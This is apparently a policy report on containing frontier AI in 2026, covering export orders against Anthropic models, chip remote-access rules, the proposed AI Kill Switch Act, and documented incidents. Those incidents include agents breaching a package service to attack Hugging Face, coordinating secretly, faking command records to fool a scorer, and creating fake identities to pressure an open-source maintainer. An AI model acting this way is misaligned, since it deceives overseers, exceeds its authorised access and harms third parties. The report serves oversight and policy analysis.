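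Anthropic's later tests supported the argument about other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, all found the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report. Every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one piece of exploit code. This is the marginal-risk argument applied to a hosted model, and it looks strong for the reported bypass. An American order also could not have withdrawn Kimi K2.7. But Anthropic ran the tests on its own behalf, and they do not show whether a better bypass would have unlocked the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic rates above those of all but the most skilled human experts. The government may have worried more about that possibility than about the reported vulnerabilities, but it never published its reasoning.

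The government lifted the order in two steps. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. This let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use the model again (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). The letter did not mention Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, which ended the order after 18 days (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 came back on 1 July.

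Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also interrupted more harmless programming work. Anthropic says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body inside the Commerce Department, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the center disagreed with another part of the department, which had treated the old safeguards as grounds for a recall.

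Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of a bypass. The draft has four criteria: how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first criterion. An agreed scale might have prevented the dispute, or at least given the two sides specific criteria to argue over.

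Some observers suspected that the government had singled out Anthropic. The Pentagon had already designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow certain military uses of its models. According to the law firm Steptoe, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution, and called it "simply cartoonish". The public record fits either explanation.

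The case shows that a hosted model is easier to contain than one whose weights are published, since Anthropic withdrew a model worldwide within hours and returned it with a better filter. The withdrawal also left people who were using Mythos 5 to repair software without it for two weeks.

### Whether access to a hosted model is an export

Foreign customers used Fable 5 without any weights leaving Anthropic's servers. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented extension of technology-transfer laws to the mere use of a technology. Commerce had often sent companies such private letters, known as "is informed" letters, but usually to stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) found no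 precedent for one that covered every foreigner.

Commerce claimed authority under two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The order also covered Canadians, which makes the second provision an odd basis for it.

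Commerce's case has some force. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Loveless (2026), explains that export controls have always applied to intangible technology as well as to goods. A model with advanced hacking skills has the sort of dual-use capability these controls exist to cover. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's country. If using a model amounts to a release of the model, the order had a fairly strong legal basis.

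Remote use of Fable 5 probably does not count as an export under US rules. Users send questions and receive answers, but never see the weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) under which a release must reveal the technology, and potential access is not enough. BIS also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that this advice was still on the BIS website in June 2026. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

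Commerce could argue that access to a model amounts to a transfer, because a rival that collects enough answers can rebuild much of the model through distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The argument is also too broad. An imitator needs thousands or millions of answers, so the danger might justify checks on bulk customers, but hardly a ban on ordinary use by one foreign programmer.

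Another route, suggested by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is to treat individual answers as technology when they contain information needed to make a controlled item. That would cover an answer explaining how to build a controlled piece of military equipment, for example. But Commerce's order named the two models and did not mention particular answers. The order's legal basis was strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights themselves, because giving someone the weights is probably a release.

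Legion, an Anthropic customer, is an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers in Canada. It sued the US government on 23 June, saying that losing access to Fable 5 threatened its existence, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It asked the court to set the order aside as beyond the government's powers. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

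### The limited launch of GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June, the day of the partial exemption for Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol, its most capable model at the time, to a small group of partners at the government's request. The request followed an executive order of 2 June that set up voluntary cooperation on such releases, and it involved no licence or export order.

About 20 organisations got access. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reports that the government approved each one individually, but OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company told the government which organisations were taking part. Nobody published the list, and other organisations had no way to apply.

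The launch resembles the staged release of GPT-2 in 2019, except that the government now had a say in who got access first. OpenAI's reasons for caution were weaker this time. It judged the model better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks, and below the "Critical" level on its own scale of cyberattack risk, though it acknowledged that tests cannot capture every way of using a model. OpenAI promised a general release within weeks and said that such a government process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from defenders, foreign partners and others.

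A request is more flexible than an export order and avoids the legal question of what counts as an export. But a company that had just seen Anthropic lose its two best models overnight was in a weak position to refuse. Without published criteria, a rejected organisation cannot know why it was left out, and Congress cannot judge whether security was a reason for the choice.

### Remote access to chips

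Anyone who steals, distils or downloads a large model still needs chips to run it. Since 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a data centre in Malaysia, for example. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of published models, but only at the right chokepoints, and that chips are the obvious candidate.

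A BIS chip rule of January 2026, published in the Federal Register, had already touched on renting by requiring certain buyers to screen their own customers and prevent unauthorized remote access. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 goes much further. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, companies from certain countries access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). The countries are Macau and those under an American arms embargo, including China. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of them.

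TPP is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip introduced in 2022, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, they would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations.

So the threshold is far too low to single out the training of frontier models. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. A low threshold still has a purpose, because 760 chips are enough to fine-tune a downloaded model or run it for many users. It also makes a large project harder to divide among many small data centres. BIS adds together the capacity of "linked" data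 centres, which share work as if they were one, but a company could still rent from unconnected centres.

The rule also applies after the chips are sold. If a data centre later starts renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence, even if the operator had no part in importing them. A centre that was already doing so has until 17 February 2027 to obtain one. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, are exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement. Suppliers also need licences to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the recipient is an American company. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises the industry to consider commenting on the threshold and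 how BIS adds up capacity.

The legal doubts resemble those about the June order. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which has not become law. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule without that act. In its announcement, BIS (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. It is unusual for an agency to say this about its own rule, and WilmerHale takes it as a sign of disagreement within the government.

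The November rule still has a firmer legal footing than the June order in one respect. Physical chips cross borders, and governments have long attached conditions to what a buyer may do with an exported item. The duties of a supplier who knows about the forbidden use would probably be hard to challenge. The duties of a foreign operator that bought its chips lawfully years ago are more doubtful, since the only new event is that it has rented out computing time. The 90-day deadline has an even weaker legal basis, because BIS does not say which prohibition those licences would give relief from.

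## Systems that left their test environments, 2026

Export licences and well-guarded weights do little to stop a model from breaking into other people's computers while it runs on its developer's servers. Between July and November 2026, several developers and a British government institute disclosed incidents in which models acted outside their limits. Most of these incidents happened during tests of hacking ability.

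### What laboratory tests had shown

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had been watching for a more drastic event, a model copying itself between computers over the internet. Its RepliBench test suite covers the separate abilities a model would need to do this, such as obtaining computing power on its own. By the time of AISI's December 2025 trends report, success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

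A model with a 60% success rate on the parts of a task has a much lower chance of completing the whole task. If self-replication took five steps in a row and a model had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all five about 8% of the time, although it could try again. AISI thought that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions at that point, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computing resources. It also had no evidence of a model spontaneously attempting to replicate.

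### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task gives an agent (a model that runs commands and uses software tools) a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it had switched off the filters that stop its public models from hacking and relied on sandboxes instead. The agents had no direct internet connection and no permission to communicate with each other, but they shared an internal service that supplied software packages.

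Agents got past both barriers through that service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message to 12 May, when an agent in a training run stored a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and left their own. By 26 May, agents had also used the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders responsible for security incidents did not learn what it meant.

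On 27 June an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the service. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found and rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had a new message board and a new way onto the internet.

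On 10 July an agent found 14 publicly exposed Hugging Face user credentials. Over the next three days the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure.

OpenAI invited three outside investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

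Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI (2026) had at first explained the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had also read the published paper on ExploitGym, and they assumed in their written reasoning that an automated scorer would check whether they had used the intended flaw. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, so the agents could not have passed such a check on many tasks. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include one.

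In their reasoning, the agents often described the attack as unauthorized or unethical, yet more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent treated as authorization. A few agents declined to take part. OpenAI had trained some of its models to delegate work to one another, and it thinks the unauthorized cooperation grew out of this training.

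Wijk and colleagues found faked records in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. In these records, an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The fakes they found were small, obvious experiments aimed at the scorer, not at people. They still matter for containment. By Babcock and colleagues' definition, it requires both sound observations of a system and control over what it does, and OpenAI lost some of each.

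The three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and could not run the research model, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running on the same model had joined the attack. They acknowledge that it may have made mistakes they missed, or even misled them. The counts of agents and messages come from large sets of records and are probably about right, but the account of motives is less certain because it depends more on how the model interpreted long, obscure transcripts.

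In its summary of the incident, OpenAI reported stolen credentials and data but no copying of weights. On 19 July, however, the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters and reached credentials for its cloud services. The same day, agents running on a second unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the package service. OpenAI had locked down the weights of the research model's family by 23 July, but on 29 July it found and shut down another saved version that was still in use.

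Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, but could not identify the model responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July and concerned activity inside the company. Responders linked this activity to the breach a day later, when credentials they had recovered matched some that Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended and ten weeks after the first note on the message board.

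Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt it gave the agents. This makes it harder for outsiders to judge the cause, although Wijk and colleagues say the instructions clearly limited the agents to the intended flaw.

### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, a model broke into a real organisation's systems, affecting three organisations in all.

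All six runs used test environments from Irregular, an outside security company. Anthropic's prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, so the models didn't have to break through anything to reach the internet.

The three models involved behaved quite differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs its reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
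- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials Mythos then used to go further. Its reasoning had noted early on that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet. It then concluded that the environment was a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.
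- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it concluded that the target was real, it stopped.

Anthropic reports that no model copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's conduct departs from what its developers intend. That seems fair for the open connection, but it understates the problem with Opus 4.7, which kept attacking a company after recognising that it was real. Anthropic suggests that newer models may respond better, but warns that three isolated incidents cannot establish this.

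Anthropic began looking for breaches on 23 July, found them the next day, and published its account on 30 July. The earliest dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing. If Hugging Face had also noticed nothing in July, Anthropic might have had no reason to look.

### Unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests

AISI had its own incident in the same month. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving them internet access and turning off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 out-of-scope actions across 10 of the runs.

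In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

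Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos took these actions in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%) and Sol in 1 of 35 (about 3%). The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the public site GitHub, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort, so the 21% is weak evidence of how often Mythos would do this elsewhere.

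The sandbox held, and the agents did not break into AISI's other systems. They did exceed the scope of their task, though AISI had not explicitly forbidden them to deceive real people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the challenge look impossible to solve legitimately. But AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because agents did the same in other runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

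On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers and stopped all the runs within an hour. The institute published its account on 4 August.

### Cases disclosed later in the year

Meta and Google have also disclosed hacking incidents from tests that Irregular oversaw, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'*. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that his company had not isolated those tests correctly and that the models had not subverted any safeguards. By his account, the network boundary was missing, as it was in Anthropic's three cases.

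In October the research company Trajectory Labs tested what agents do when a task has no solution. It asked them for the official answers to nonexistent mathematical problems, supposedly from a test owned by the research group Epoch AI, and repeatedly told them never to give up. About 40 agents then probed Epoch AI's live website for administrators' credentials and private records, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian article relaying BleepingComputer's reporting. Some posed as Epoch AI staff. Trajectory Labs moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, but several agents recognised the copy and returned to the real site.

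Epoch AI noticed the activity and set up a channel for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours, it received 487 messages and more than 36,000 requests to a decoy it had prepared. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. The case is the clearest example of a prompt contributing to the result, since the agents had an impossible task and an order never to stop, although nobody had told them to hack a website or impersonate anyone.

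On 18 November OpenAI disclosed a milder case from a few weeks earlier, in which no boundary failed. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* reports that an agent had written scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI is not certain of the cause but suspects a side effect of training meant to make models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read.

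| Case | Boundary that failed | Did weights leave? | Cause | Who noticed | Time to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | Network isolation; separation between agents | None reported | Setup and conduct | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | OpenAI's disclosure came 8 days after the attack ended |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Network isolation, left open by mistake | No | Mainly setup; conduct varied by model | Anthropic, in a later review | 6 days after discovery; at least 3 months after the earliest breach |
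| AISI's tests | Scope of the task; internet access was deliberate | None reported | Setup and conduct | AISI's security team | 7 days after discovery |
| Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI | Scope of the task; network restrictions | None reported | Setup, especially the prompt, and conduct | Epoch AI | About 4 weeks |

### Poor security or the models' own conduct

Many security specialists regard these incidents as ordinary security failures. Forrester's *An AI security facepalm* criticises OpenAI for trusting the sandbox while explicitly pushing the models in it to defeat obstacles. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) focuses on the warnings OpenAI missed. Others doubt that the agents had a hostile purpose. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and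 was somewhat cautious as it explored what it could do, according to Fortune (2026).

The security criticism is largely right, and OpenAI accepts much of it. The company already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate probably makes the monitors look slightly better than they are, because OpenAI improved them after the attack using what it had learned from it. An alert would also have helped only if staff acted on it, and in June the staff on call had traced one to the message board and let the test continue.

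Lahav's explanation does not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which began in OpenAI's own research environment. The agents there had no open connection to the internet and reached it by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package service. An operator can quickly close a connection left open by mistake (Lahav says Irregular fixed its error the same day), but protecting against undiscovered flaws is much harder.

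Poor setup also cannot explain why models behaved differently under similar conditions. In Anthropic's tests, three models had the same false information about the internet, but only one stopped when it recognised a real target. In most of AISI's runs, the model stayed within bounds despite the open connection. These results suggest that a model's training affects what it does when a barrier is not in place, although they did not come from controlled experiments.

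OpenAI's follow-up test supports both explanations. When OpenAI gave a model the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold, so the setup evidently matters a great deal. But if the same reduction had applied evenly to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would have remained, and one agent was enough to find the exposed credentials.

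Intent is harder to judge. Anthropic saw no evidence that a model was pursuing its own goal in any of its three cases. In the Hugging Face case, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access and information for the group, sometimes at the risk of failing their own test. Their goal had changed, though the new one still came from the attempt to pass the test. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed a simpler explanation than "rogue agency", which is that a system trying very hard to complete a task may communicate, hide information and influence whoever marks the result because doing so helps it complete the task.

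The commenter was responding to *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), in which one of the three investigators explains why she found the incident worse than she had expected. She found hundreds of agents coordinating, making sacrifices for one another and learning to falsify their own records, whereas she had assumed that a few agents broke out separately and went looking for answers. Six months earlier, the typical documented case of cheating was a single agent that edited a test or opened an answer file. She thinks the agents could easily have hidden their activity better if they had been trying to fool people instead of a scorer.

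Cotra says the incident feels more than halfway from those earlier cases to a full AI takeover. This is an impression rather than a measurement, and a takeover would need several further steps that nobody has observed. She thinks that within six months agents will probably be able to run covertly and persistently inside an AI company, and that they could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them. Her argument about trends does not depend on a single case. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

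The dispute over the agents' intent matters less for containment than for choosing a remedy. Hugging Face had to replace the same credentials whether the agents were malicious or merely persistent. If agents cross boundaries because a task is impossible, developers can train them to report the problem and stop, as OpenAI now says it is doing. Such training would be much less reassuring for a model that had escape as a goal and could fake compliance.

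### Kinds of uncontainment observed so far

In all the confirmed breaches, models acted outside their authorized bounds, reaching networks, computers or people that their operators had not meant them to reach. At OpenAI, they also communicated secretly and tampered with some of the records. The operators could still stop the runs once they understood what was happening. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that OpenAI had lost control of a large part of its computing infrastructure. This was true for some days, until OpenAI regained control.

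None of these accounts describes self-exfiltration. The evidence that it did not happen is fairly strong in Anthropic's cases, because the company reviewed the runs and says that no model exfiltrated itself. The evidence is weaker for OpenAI, because its agents had administrator access to internal systems and its outside investigators did not examine the extent of the compromise. OpenAI did ask the security company CrowdStrike to help check its main findings.

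AISI's reassurance from December 2025 now looks partly out of date. The institute had doubted that models could gain access to new computing resources and keep it, but in July 2026 agents did both for several days. Nothing suggests that the agents tried to move their weights or looked for hardware that could run them.

The July incidents also showed that access can outlast the agent that gained it. At OpenAI, one model used keys that another had left behind, and at AISI, later agents picked up accounts and instructions from an earlier one. This went further than a single unauthorized action but was not self-replication, because the agents did not transfer any model weights. To restore containment, an operator therefore has to stop the run and also remove whatever the agent left behind, including on websites the operator does not control.

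## Shutdown powers and other government responses, July to December 2026

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require the largest AI providers to be able to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. How much it would help contain AI systems depends on its definitions, which may not cover the attack that prompted the bill.

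### Who the bill covers and what they must be able to do

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to any "covered technology", an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at American cloud prices. (The text Lieu's office published is dated 13 July, ten days before he introduced the bill.) A company is a "covered entity" if it operates a covered technology, or a system that incorporates one, and offers the technology to third parties through an API, a hosted service or something similar. Together with its affiliates, it must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Anyone who runs or offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

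Homeland Security would act through its cyber-defence arm, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Within 90 days of enactment, CISA would have to issue rules requiring every covered entity to maintain the ability to:

1. stop the system's inference, the computation that produces its answers and actions;
2. end users' access to it;
3. suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the government identifies as a risk; and
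4. shut the system down.

The bill does not explain how the fourth ability differs from the first. The third would probably be used most often, because it would let a provider suspend one abusive account without cutting off hospitals that rely on the same model.

CISA would also have to consider gentler measures, such as slowing the system, giving it less computing power, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version, but the bill does not oblige it to adopt any of them. It would also have to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. CISA's voluntary standards for shutting a system down are due 180 days after enactment, three months later than the binding rules, so companies might have to build the shutdown switch before they see the standards.

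### What counts as an incident

A company would have 15 days from becoming aware of a "covered incident" to report it. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; and
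- a "loss-of-control scenario".

In a loss-of-control scenario, an AI system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include acting against instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without authorization, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorized access to its own weights.

The California, New York and Illinois laws do not define loss of control, and they generally require a report only after an injury. The House bill would require a company to report a model that had gained access to its own weights, even if the model had not yet copied them.

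The definition is also very broad. If a shopping agent with a $50 spending limit raised the limit to $60 to finish an order, it would arguably have altered a safety restriction without authorization, and the company would have to report it to Homeland Security. A provider with millions of agents in use might file so many such reports that officials would struggle to find the serious ones. The bill forgives a company's own minor violations if the company corrects them within 30 days, but it has no similar exception for minor incidents.

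The bill does not apply when a human steals the weights or a rival distills the model. It therefore helps contain what a system does but does little to prevent proliferation.

### Orders, appeals and penalties

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after determining that a covered incident had occurred, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order could require any action proportionate to the incident, up to a full shutdown. The company would then have to preserve the weights and the system's operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would have to verify compliance independently through an audit, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. The Secretary would also have to report to Congress, though the bill sets no deadline.

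A company that objected would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not decide within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. The government lifted its June order against Anthropic after 18 days, which suggests that a shutdown could easily be over before a court ruled on it. The bill sets no expiry date for orders. It also does not require the Secretary to give the company reasons, although the lack of detail was one of Anthropic's main complaints in June.

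The maximum penalty is $2 million per day for an ordinary violation and $20 million per day for a violation of the emergency provisions, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Defying an emergency order for 25 days could therefore bring $500 million in penalties, about a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. The state laws allow penalties of between $1 million and $3 million per violation.

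*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to both the Hugging Face attack and the Commerce Department's awkward use of export law against Anthropic. The second claim is doubtful because the bill's text allows a shutdown order only after a covered incident has occurred, although the sponsors' summary describes a power to shut down any system that can cause catastrophic harm. When Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards, the model did not resist a shutdown or, as far as anyone has reported, hide anything or pursue a goal of its own, so the Secretary could probably not have suspended it under this bill. A government worried about what people might do with a model would still have to use export law or something like it.

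### Prospects in Congress

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, before the new Congress starts on 3 January. If that fails, he would have to reintroduce it. He would be well placed to do so, because Democrats will control the House and on 18 November they elected him caucus chair, the fourth-ranking post among House Democrats.

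Moran's fellow Republican Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, also endorsed a kill switch on 8 October, at an event covered in MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Guthrie and Lieu both opposed slowing AI development, and Guthrie argued that a global pause would be hard to enforce and could leave the United States behind China. A kill switch probably appeals to both parties because it restricts almost nothing until a system misbehaves.

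### The July attack and the exclusion for tests

The bill covers four kinds of incident, and only when they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* quotes OpenAI as saying that the Hugging Face incident "occurred during an internal evaluation". If the exclusion applies to everything that happens during an evaluation, the bill would not have covered the attack.

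The government could reply that the attack was not part of any red-teaming. Under the bill, red-teaming must take place in a controlled environment, simulate real-world conditions and use adversarial methods to look for flaws, and agents running code on Hugging Face's servers had left the controlled environment. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill neither defines nor confines to controlled environments, and a fixed set of hacking tasks with an automated scorer is certainly structured. A court might limit the phrase to tests that resemble red-teaming, because otherwise the detailed definition of red-teaming would have little effect. OpenAI would probably have the better argument from the bill's wording, although the bill's purpose would favour the government.

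CISA could not resolve the doubt by itself. Roll Call reported that the agency would decide which incidents the bill covers, but the bill lets the agency revise only the definitions of covered entity and covered technology. Congress could resolve the doubt with one sentence ending the exclusion as soon as a system affects a computer, network or person outside the test. Some exclusion is sensible, since developers might test less if they had to report every misbehaviour they deliberately provoked in a sandbox.

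Even if the bill had covered the attack, the shutdown ability it required would have made little difference. OpenAI could already stop its agents, but its staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June. The duty to report might have helped more. If that alert had made OpenAI "aware" of a covered incident, its report would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. If OpenAI became aware only with the alarm of 19 July, the report would have been due on 3 August, almost two weeks after the company voluntarily disclosed the attack.

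### Unreleased models

Read literally, the bill covers a technology only if the company offers "such technology" to third parties and has earned $500 million from that specific technology. Most of the agents involved in July ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released, which meets neither condition.

Read literally, the bill would also exempt models during the calendar year they go on sale, because its revenue test uses the previous year's revenue. A model launched in June 2026 earned nothing in 2025, so the bill could not cover it before January 2027, however dangerous it was. Because leading developers release new models every few months, the most powerful model on the market would usually be exempt.

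Congress is unlikely to have intended that. A more sensible reading is that a company qualifies through its covered AI business as a whole and must then be able to shut down every covered system it operates. The wording partly supports this, because the duty to be able to stop inference applies to "a covered technology of such covered entity", not only to the product that earned the revenue. On that reading, OpenAI's research model would be covered if developing it had used more than $100 million of computing.

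CISA could settle this point by rule, since it would have to update both definitions within 90 days and every year after that. It would have to consider what the models can do and whether a company's work might advance capabilities that matter to national security. But to cover a start-up that spent $2 billion on training a model and sold nothing, CISA would have to drop conditions that Congress had written into the law, and a court might not allow that.

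The Frontier Act, a rival House bill, deals with internal models more directly. The text published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office defines catastrophic risk to include risks from a developer's own development, storage or use of a model, as well as from deployment. Large developers would have to report such risks even when they arose from internal use, according to the office's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026).

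### Copies of an open-weight model

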